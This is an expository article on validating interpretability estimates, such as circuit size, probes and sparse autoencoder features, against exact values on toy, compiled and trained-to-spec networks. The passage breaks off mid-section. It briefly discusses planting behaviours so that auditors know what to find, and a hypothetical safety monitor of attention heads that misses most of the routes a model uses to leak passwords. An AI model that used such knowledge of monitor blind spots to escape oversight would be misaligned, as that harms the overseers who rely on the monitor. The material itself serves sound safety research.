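# Validating estimates of neural-network properties that can be computed exactly only on small models

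## Exact values on small networks and estimates on large ones

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of written rules. Training sets these numbers by running the network on data, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and changing every number slightly to reduce the difference. Because nobody picks the numbers individually, the people who train a network generally do not know how it reaches its answers. The field of interpretability studies the inside of networks to find out. AI safety researchers use it for questions that outputs alone may not settle, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests also contains a mechanism for behaving badly elsewhere.

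Researchers can compute some internal properties exactly on a small network. For example, they can find the smallest number of parts that the network needs for a given task by trying every combination of parts. A large language model has far too many combinations to try, so researchers estimate the number instead. These estimates are hard to check because there is no exact value to compare them with.

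The *target quantity* is the property one wants to know, defined independently of any method for estimating it. An *estimator* is any procedure that returns an approximate value of it, and an *exact measurement* is a value that comes from the full computation. A *toy model* is a network small or simple enough for that computation. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable language models of its time, is far too large for it. Much early interpretability research deliberately used toy models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a research site of the AI company Anthropic, describes toy models of neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, built so that the phenomenon "can be fully understood". Anthropic now reports that it increasingly applies its methods to real models, where researchers can't check results against that kind of full understanding.

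### Inside a language model

A network's *weights* are the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, mentions a model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately through units called neurons. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, writes the computation as a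 running sum. Each head and MLP layer adds its contribution to the total at a position, and a last step converts the final total into a score for every possible next token.

A *component* is one attention head, one MLP layer or one neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) lists 124 million weights for the same model and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, or 36,864 neurons in total.

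*Activation patching* tests what a component does by replacing its activation with one from another input and measuring the change in output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model is first given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. It is then given "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In a third run, the model is given the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this conclusion is narrow, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts and the result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment.

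Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one stands for one recognisable thing.

Patching gives an exact definition of the size of a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines μ(*S*) as the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the correct answer for the other prompt when all the components in a set *S* are patched together. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest *S* with μ(*S*) > τ. The paper measures it on sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Ann handed the keys to",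 where the right continuation is "Tom". For the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small, it computes μ for all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs, about 33.6 million combinations. At τ = 0.9, the circuit size is three heads. This value is exact for those heads and prompts, but it can't be computed over all possible prompts because nobody can list them.

### Why exact computation stops

The most common obstacle to exact computation is computing time. Ten components have 2¹⁰ subsets, so testing them all takes 1,024 runs per prompt. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and testing a billion of them every second would take roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years. Dividing the model into smaller parts increases the number of subsets further. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 candidate connections between the heads of GPT-2, and the number of subsets of its 36,864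 neurons has about 11,000 digits.

Removing components one at a time does not reliably get round this, because it can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example, a network that has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should output *b*. The network combines the outputs of its parts by exclusive or, which cancels two equal values. Three of the parts compute *b*, *a* and *a*. Together they give the right output, since the two copies of *a* cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the output, so the set seems minimal, but removing both copies of *a* at once leaves *b*, a correct circuit of size one. Redundancy causes a related failure, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an OR gate. When either of two components is enough to produce the output, disabling just one changes nothing,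 so testing them separately makes both seem unnecessary.

Better search algorithms do not solve the problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove that many questions about circuits are NP-hard, so no known algorithm answers every case quickly, and that many are hard even to approximate. These results hold even for plain multilayer networks without attention. Easier questions about the same network may still have exact answers. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs, and He and colleagues checked them all to establish that no pair suffices. Whether a network counts as a toy model therefore depends on the quantity being computed, and GPT-2 small counts as one for pairs of heads but not for arbitrary sets. The exact effect of a training document is also impractical to compute, because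 it requires retraining the model without that document. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model.

For other properties, more computing power would not help, because the exact method exists only for special networks. One example is verification, which means proving that a statement holds for every input in a continuous region, including inputs nobody tested. Hadad and colleagues note that an exact solution exists when the network and the conditions are piecewise linear (made of straight segments). Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, are piecewise linear. Transformer attention heads are not, because they multiply activations together and take exponentials. Even for piecewise-linear networks, practitioners often compute upper and lower bounds instead of the exact solution to save time. Similarly, the local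 learning coefficient, which measures how flat the training error is around a network's weights, has exact formulas for linear networks but is estimated for language models.

In the remaining cases, the answer is known only because someone wrote the network's weights by hand to follow a chosen algorithm, and so knows which components implement it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss such handcrafted networks as a source of ground truth, but warn that findings on toy models may not generalise. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides some direct evidence for this warning. It applied statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each one preserves the model's behaviour, contains all of it, and has no superfluous parts. The hard-coded circuits had these properties, while the circuits from trained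 transformers had them to varying degrees, so success on handcrafted networks shows only that a method works on unusually tidy cases.

For large models, the counterpart of a handcrafted network is a *planted answer*, a behaviour or fact that researchers train into a model so that auditors know what they should find. It provides a known answer only about the planted item.

### Four substitutes for the exact value

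*Numerical approximation* uses the large model itself but replaces the exact calculation with one that takes less compute. Shapley values, for example, divide the credit for an output among a set of features. Each feature's share is the average change it causes when it is added, over all orders in which the features could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that the exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations for *d* features, which is generally infeasible above about 20 features. The usual remedy is to average over a random sample instead. Another is to drop terms. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) treats the 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer as the features and keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs. This leaves 78 of 4,095 terms, on the assumption that interactions among three or more heads are weak or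 mostly redundant. Attribution patching is also a numerical approximation, since it replaces many patching runs with one calculation from gradients.

An approximation of this kind can err in a known direction. The search algorithm in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for small sufficient sets of components without trying every subset, so each size it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. The search succeeds on 96% of predictions in some models and on 44% in others. Sampling prompts adds a separate error. When He and colleagues judged circuits from 100 prompts by the usual practice of treating the sample result as the true value, they accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point.

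A *learned predictor* is an estimator that is itself a trained model. Researchers compute the exact value of a property on many toy models, train a predictor to map a network's measurements to that value, and run the predictor on the large model. Engineers use the same design to replace slow physical simulations. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026), on predicting how concrete deforms, describes such predictors as reliable only on materials statistically similar to those in training. Predictors of network properties have the same limitation. The paper proposes testing similarity by comparing the predictor's internal activations on old and new cases, which requires no exact calculation. Such a test can flag an unfamiliar case but doesn't measure the size of the error.

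*Extrapolation from smaller models* fits a trend to exact or careful measurements at several sizes and extends it to larger models. This requires a quantity that changes smoothly with size, and circuit size is a poor candidate. He et al. measured how many attention heads three sibling models use to recall a country's capital, a task on which all three are at least 99.9% accurate. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights need three, two and three heads respectively. A line through the two smaller models would have predicted fewer than two heads in the largest.

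*Measurement on a different model* uses no trend and applies the value from one model to another unchanged, typically from an open model to a closed one that outsiders cannot inspect. This assumes that models with similar abilities work alike. He and colleagues tested a favourable case, ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differ only in their random starting point. All ten are 91 to 99% accurate on the task with the two names. One head carries the answer in two of the runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set that the search found has five heads. If circuit size varies this much between runs of the same training recipe, a value from another company's model is weak evidence of it. Other quantities may well vary less, but this has to be shown for each one.

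### Three parts of the error

The total error of an estimate splits into parts that need different checks. Write *E* for the estimate, *T* for the exact value of the target quantity and *P* for the property that people actually care about, all on the same scale. Then the error on the frontier model is

*E* − *P* = toy error + shift error + mismatch,

where the toy error is the average of *E* − *T* over toy models, the shift error is the amount by which *E* − *T* on the frontier model differs from that average, and the mismatch is *T* − *P* on the frontier model. The parts carry signs, so they can cancel, and an estimate may come out right by luck.

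Toy error is the easy part to measure, since *T* is available, but even a small error has to be compared with a baseline. A *null comparison* is the score a method gets when there is nothing to find, or when it has no access to the model's internals. He et al. computed exact circuit sizes for 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, and found a size of two in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Answering "three" every time, without looking at any network, would be right in 19 cases and never off by more than one. An estimator has to do better than this to show that it has learned anything from the networks themselves.

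Averages can also hide rare large errors. In another experiment, the same group estimated integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, by fitting substitute networks to 262,144 interventions. In each intervention, they set the states of the system's units and recorded the states that followed. The fits were almost perfect, yet 1% of them gave values that were off by more than 20%. The calculation selects one way of cutting the system in two and then measures the damage from that cut, so a tiny change can switch the selection and make the result jump. Circuit size also depends on a selection, and it jumps in the same way when a set of heads crosses the threshold.

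Shift error comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases an estimator was fitted or tested on and the cases it is applied to. It can be measured clearly in a physics simulation, where the exact solver still runs on the new cases. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports scores on R², a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On held-out data similar to its training data, the learned predictor scored between 0.87 and 0.94 for changes in radiation, energy and momentum. On a simulation at a new resolution, its score for energy fell to between 0.06 and 0.32. Its score for electron fraction was still 0.90 to 0.98, so good transfer on one output did not guarantee it on another. In a further test, training on two resolutions together lowered the energy score from −0.08 to −0.92. Shift error is the hardest part of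 the error to measure for a frontier model, because nobody can compute the exact values to compare with the estimates.

Even with unlimited computing power, the quantity researchers compute could differ from the property they want to measure. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the formulas that *Interpretability in the Wild* used to call a circuit complete and minimal. They constructed circuits that pass as minimal but contain a smaller circuit that also passes, and incomplete circuits that become complete when one removes components. Researchers sometimes change the quantity knowingly. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats the search for exact circuits as intractable and gives each connection a graded weight instead of including or excluding it. These weights are easier to compute but measure something somewhat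 different. Sparse autoencoders are trained for sparsity, the use of few features at a time, which Sharkey and colleagues regard as a poor proxy for what researchers want from features.

In a hypothetical example, a company worries that its model repeats passwords from earlier in a conversation, and wants to monitor every attention head involved. It decides to estimate the size of the smallest set of heads sufficient for the behaviour. It trains 500 toy models with ten heads each, computes the exact size for each by checking all 1,024 subsets of its heads, and fits a predictor on 400 of the models. On the other 100, the predictor overstates the size by 0.1 heads on average and is almost never off by more than one.

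The predictor returns 4 on the frontier model. Suppose the exact value, which we can't compute, is 19. The predictor's training examples included no answers above ten. Suppose also that the frontier model can repeat a password by several independent routes, which use 60 heads in total. The smallest sufficient set covers only the shortest route. In the toy models, the size of that set matched the total number of heads used across all routes, because ten heads left room for only one route.

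| Part of the error | Calculation | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Toy error | average over the 100 held-out toy models | +0.1 |
| Shift error | (4 − 19) − 0.1 | −15.1 |
| Mismatch | 19 − 60 | −41 |
| Total | 4 − 60 | −56 |

The company can see only the top row. More toy models or a better predictor could bring that row to zero without improving the answer for the frontier model. Running the full calculation on the frontier model, if a computer could do it, would replace the estimate of 4 with the exact value, 19. The monitor would still miss 41 of the 60 heads because the company chose a target quantity that counts only one route.

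## Deciding what the estimate must get right

In the password example, the largest error came from the choice of target quantity, and the company could have caught it before training a single toy model. The first step of a validation is to write down four things: the target quantity, the population of models and inputs it refers to, the decision that depends on it, and the error that the decision can bear. Suppose the company can afford a monitor that reads at most 50 attention heads, and will filter the model's outputs instead if more heads than that can carry a password. Its statement might be:

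- *Target quantity:* the number of heads that lie on at least one route, where a route is a set of heads that is enough to repeat the password and stops being enough if it loses any head.
- *Population:* the released model and its fine-tuned versions, in conversations that contain a password.
- *Decision:* build the monitor if the number is 50 or lower, and filter outputs otherwise.
- *Tolerable error:* at most a 5% chance of reporting 50 or fewer when the true number is higher, and at most a 20% chance of the opposite mistake, which costs money but leaks nothing.

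With 60 heads involved, the company should filter outputs. It would instead build the monitor if it relied on the predictor's estimate of 4, or on 19, the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

The population must be chosen with similar care. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question about the main character made the language model Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Such groups of neurons had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question but much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

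The tolerable error also has a lower limit, because even exact measurements contain some numerical noise, and an estimate can't be shown to be more accurate than the values used to check it. When Yavuz repeated 30 measurements per question with different computing settings, the largest discrepancies were 0.125 to 0.5 points on the scale of the model's output scores, depending on the model.

### How the use determines the error measure

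An estimator that doubles every value ranks models correctly but can put them on the wrong side of a fixed limit. Suppose that 30, 45 and 60 heads can carry a password in three models, so the estimator returns 60, 90 and 120. A company could still use these estimates to audit the most affected model first. But with the limit at 50 heads, it would reject the monitor for all three models, although the monitor would work for the first two. An estimator that halves every value also preserves the order, but the company would then approve the monitor for the third model and leave some heads unwatched.

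For *ranking*, a suitable measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in two orderings and equals 1 when the orderings agree. The doubling estimator scores 1, even though its R² on the same three models is −13.5, far worse than always guessing the average. Rank correlation can overstate how well an estimator ranks models if the test models are too far apart. Toy models with two and nine heads are easier to order than frontier models with 58 and 61, so the test models should be as close together as the models in the real decision.

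For *thresholding*, the relevant measures are the rates of missed cases and false alarms, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. The average error is a poor guide, since an error of five heads is harmless when the true number is 20 but can reverse the decision when it is 48. Yavuz's data contain an example. Adding up the effects of individual neurons gives an estimate for any set of them, and takes 12 measurements instead of one for each of the 4,096 subsets. In three language models, these sums typically explained 84 to 90% of the variation in the exact effects after rescaling, but the exact effects were only about 0.8 times as large as the sums. The model's answer flips when removing a set takes away more than its whole preference for the right answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, where the factor is 0.78, a set whose members add up to 110% of that preference would on average remove only 86%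 of it. The sums are useful for ranking sets, but they predict too many flips.

For *tracking change during training*, the estimate must accurately measure the difference between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. A constant error cancels out of this difference, so only errors that change between checkpoints matter. For example, if the true number stays at 40 while the estimate is 2 too high at the start and 12 too high at the end, the estimate wrongly shows a rise of 10.

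*Reporting an absolute value* is the most demanding use. The average signed error, which measures consistent bias, must be small, and the stated uncertainty must be accurate. If an estimator gives 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the exact value in tests.

| Use | Suitable error measure | Effect of doubling every value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Rank correlation among similar models | None |
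| Thresholding | Missed cases and false alarms at the limit | More false alarms |
| Tracking change | Error in the difference between checkpoints | Right direction and timing, twice the size |
| Absolute value | Average signed error and interval coverage | Every value 100% too high |

### Explanations as surrogate models

Interpretability methods often aim to find a circuit or an algorithm instead of a number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account that covers these cases. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen range of causal queries, such as what the network would output if a certain attention head's activation were zero.

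An interpretability task then has three ingredients: the set ℰ of admissible explanations, a distribution μ that fixes how much each query counts, and a measure *D* of the error in an answer. The error of an explanation *e* is

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*) over queries *q* drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest *L*. If the lowest value is high, no admissible explanation is adequate, and a better search won't help. Researchers using existing methods already make these choices, usually without stating them. A *probe*, for example, is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Its admissible explanations are usually linear maps, and its error is the share of cases it gets wrong or a similar score. Researchers can still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but the framework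 requires them to report the choice.

A task is *identifiable* if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, not counting differences the researchers declared irrelevant. If several explanations tie, collecting more answers to the same queries cannot separate them.

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The allowed explanations are the four subsets of the components, with any component outside the subset set to 0. If the only query is the network's output for a given *X*, then {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all have zero error. Preferring smaller subsets rules out {*A*, *B*} but leaves {*A*} and {*B*} tied. Since swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

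Queries about interventions can distinguish the explanations {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*}. Forcing *A* to 1 while *X* is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation {*B*} gives 0 because it omits *A*. If *X* is 0 half the time and five queries count equally (one with no intervention, and one each for forcing *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 and *B* to 1), then {*A*} and {*B*} each have an error of 0.2, while {*A*, *B*} still has none.

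The example also shows that a circuit's size may be identifiable even when the circuit is not. With the single query, we can't tell which component is the smallest circuit, but we know its size is one. With the interventions, the only perfect circuit has size two. Both sizes are exact, and they differ for the same reason as the head counts of 19 and 60 in the password example.

Ties are common in practice. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, and listed every circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Yavuz found similar ambiguity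 in pretrained language models, using questions whose answer flips when the full group of 12 neurons is used. For 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neuron in common can each flip the answer alone. For those questions, naming either subset as "the" responsible neurons is an arbitrary choice.

Validation can become uninformative if it admits too many explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. It proves that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which cannot do the task with the two names, still matched an algorithm for it in 100% of tests that swapped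 activations between inputs.

### Findings on random networks

Networks with random weights provide a null comparison because they have learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for false positives.

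Méloux and colleagues repeated three ordinary probing experiments and compared the results with those from 100 randomised copies of the model. In one experiment, they trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences to tell from each layer of the language model BERT whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer, but on no layer did their results differ significantly from those on the randomised copies. In another, the probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences, and they did better on BERT than on the copies only in the middle layers.

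The last experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. These embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was highly significant, at about 25 standard deviations.

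BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the copies grows in the later layers and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. But the experiment does show that accuracy above chance is not evidence of learning. The place-name difference, at 25 standard deviations, could still be too small to matter for a decision.

The significance test itself is simple. Run the whole method on *B* random networks and count the number *k* that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

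*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 random networks reaches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. Twenty random networks are therefore enough for the usual 5% level, and 100 can bring *p* down to about 0.01.

### Choosing a null comparison

Each null comparison can rule out one alternative explanation for a good score. Repeating the measurement on a model with random weights tests whether the score comes from the architecture and the input instead of from training. Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure would score well on arbitrary labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes that sort a model's activations into three classes with 69 to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 33%, which is chance. The probes therefore don't succeed with arbitrary labels, but the correct labels may still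 be readable from the input words alone, as they were for sentiment in the randomised copies of BERT.

Comparing an estimator with a simple statistic tests whether it needs the network's internals. For the 30 recurrent networks of He and colleagues, one such statistic was the constant answer "three". *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a subtler case, in which a language model reads the weights of small image classifiers and says what they classify. It correctly named all ten categories of one network. But that network had the same input size and number of outputs as a famous dataset, CIFAR-10, and the language model also gave CIFAR-10 categories for a satellite-image network with the same input size. Shape was not the only clue, because the language model gave different descriptions of two networks with the same shape but different weights.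 A fair baseline here is a guess from the shape alone. For auditing tools, the equivalent baseline is an auditor who sees only the model's transcripts.

Yavuz shows how a null can be too easy to beat. In a test on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons of Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison shows that the model needs the selected neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry anything about a particular city. Overwriting them with their own values from other capital questions had almost no effect, since their activations hardly vary between questions. Similarly, *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of biological data and reports that many signals passed weak nulls but vanished under stricter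 ones.

The quickest comparisons should come first. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), on models of brain recordings, starts with simple handcrafted features and moves on to random weights and shuffled labels only if the claim holds up against them. The company could do the same with its predictor of circuit size. It would first compare the predictor with a constant answer and a formula based only on the number of heads, then with a predictor trained on shuffled sizes. The comparisons should use held-out models and an error measure that suits the decision. The predictor passes only if it beats the best of these baselines by enough to affect that decision.

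Estimators that use a network's weights can also be checked with a change that should not affect the estimate. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reorders the neurons in each hidden layer together with their connections, which leaves the network's function unchanged. If an estimate of circuit size changes after this reordering, it depends on the order in which the file lists the neurons.

Most of these comparisons take little enough compute to run on large models. Méloux and colleagues note that rotating the activations at random or randomising a single block of layers takes no more than one run of the model.

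### Real structure in random networks

One objection to random-weight comparisons is that random networks can perform real computation, so a finding on one may be correct. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. Zhong and Andreas froze the random inner layers of small transformers and trained only the input and output embeddings. With 1,024 numbers per token, these models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and retrieving an item from a list. Some of their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) obtained similar sparse-autoencoder scores from both kinds of network. They also concede that the method may be describing simple computation that random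 networks really perform.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output embeddings and left the other layers random, which is close to what a probe does, accuracy on unseen examples of modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number) fell to 0.4%, but accuracy on checking whether parentheses balance was still 92%. Some properties are therefore easy to read from random layers while others are nearly impossible, and finding out which requires running the comparison.

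Méloux and colleagues reply that the quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds to the random one. In the part-of-speech experiment, much of the grammatical information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so its presence in BERT's trained layers doesn't show what those layers compute. Méloux and colleagues do not conclude from the experiment that most of BERT's layers lack this information.

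Validation also requires choosing how to measure differences, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar pictures for trained networks and networks with random parameters. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices. The comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, and it included pixels whose score is zero by construction. When they corrected both for one of the methods, integrated gradients, the results for the two networks were uncorrelated.

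The reply works for claims about learning, but some target quantities are also well defined on random networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports several valid circuits in untrained networks that happen to compute a logic gate, so an estimator that found none there would be wrong. For such a quantity, estimates on a random toy model should be compared with the exact value, which need not be zero.

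## Testing an estimator on networks whose answer is known

An estimator that beats its null comparisons has detected something real, but its values may still be wrong. To check them, researchers need a case with a known answer. They can translate a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a prescribed circuit, or generate artificial activations from features they chose. They can also use deep linear networks, the small trained networks of the AlgZoo collection, or large models with planted answers.

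### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two kinds of instruction match the transformer's two kinds of layer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

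One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens lead to a variable *is_x* (1 for "x" and 0 otherwise), and *is_x* leads to the fraction.
2. It lists every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
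3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention block, using a library of blocks designed by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It joins the blocks, giving every variable its own directions in the running sum.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting model has a running sum of 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds the answer. One MLP layer and one attention head perform all the computation. Researchers therefore know exactly which component computes each variable and where the model stores it. They can score a circuit-finding method by comparing the connections it selects with those the program uses.

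In compiled models, most weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make these models more realistic by training a compression of the running sum. The model for counting "x" still worked when its running sum was compressed from 14 numbers to 6. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The compressed model appeared to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled one used a separate direction for every possible position. The program no longer described the network exactly, so only part of the answer was still known.

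### Networks trained to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start from a known circuit and train a new transformer to implement it. They assign each step of the circuit to a component of the transformer. During training, they patch a step and its matching component, replacing each one's value with its value on another input, and penalise the transformer if its output then differs from the circuit's. With this penalty alone, components without an assigned step could still affect the output, so the training also patches those components and penalises any resulting change.

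The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the two-name task. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of patching gave the required output on every validation input. These models' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

The known answer covers less than in a compiled model, because it establishes which components matter on inputs from the task but not how each one does its calculation. The answer also depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

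AUROC scores a circuit-finding method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components to keep. On the 16 main models, ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), though an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC.

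The way the networks were made may explain part of this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores. Such small gradients would handicap some gradient-based methods, but a language model may not have them.

### Activations built from known features

Sparse autoencoders need a different test, because networks that perform one small task have too few features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum of features:

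*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where *f*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *a*ᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. *Superposition* means that there are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. In one experiment, small networks had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with the directions arranged as a pentagon.

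The pentagon shows why recovering features is hard. Put the five directions at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and read each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Ignoring everything below 0.4 leaves the correct feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the activation is

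*f*₁ + *f*₃ = (1, 0) + (−0.81, 0.59) = (0.19, 0.59) = 0.62 *f*₂.

This is exactly what feature 2 alone would produce with strength 0.62. The same threshold now removes both features that are present and keeps one that is absent.

A sparse autoencoder sees only the activations and has to find both the directions and the strengths. The basic version makes a reconstruction *x̂* = *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where *b* is a learned constant, the *d*ⱼ are learned directions and the *z*ⱼ are strengths it computes from *x*. Training minimises the average of

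‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength. In the pentagon, both explanations reconstruct the activation perfectly. The true one has a penalty of 2λ and the false one a penalty of 0.62λ, so the training objective prefers the false one. Such coincidences are much rarer with hundreds of dimensions, but good reconstruction still doesn't prove that the features are right.

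With artificial activations, researchers know the direction and strength of every true feature, so they can measure how well a method recovers the features separately from how well it reconstructs the activations. They compare each true direction with the learned ones by cosine similarity. They can also treat a learned feature as a detector for the true one and compute its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences that it detects.

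### How many known features autoencoders recover

The easiest tests give the autoencoder the true number of features and the number active at a time, which nobody knows for a language model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the default setup has 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active at a time. The autoencoder likewise has a dictionary of 100 features and uses five of them per activation.

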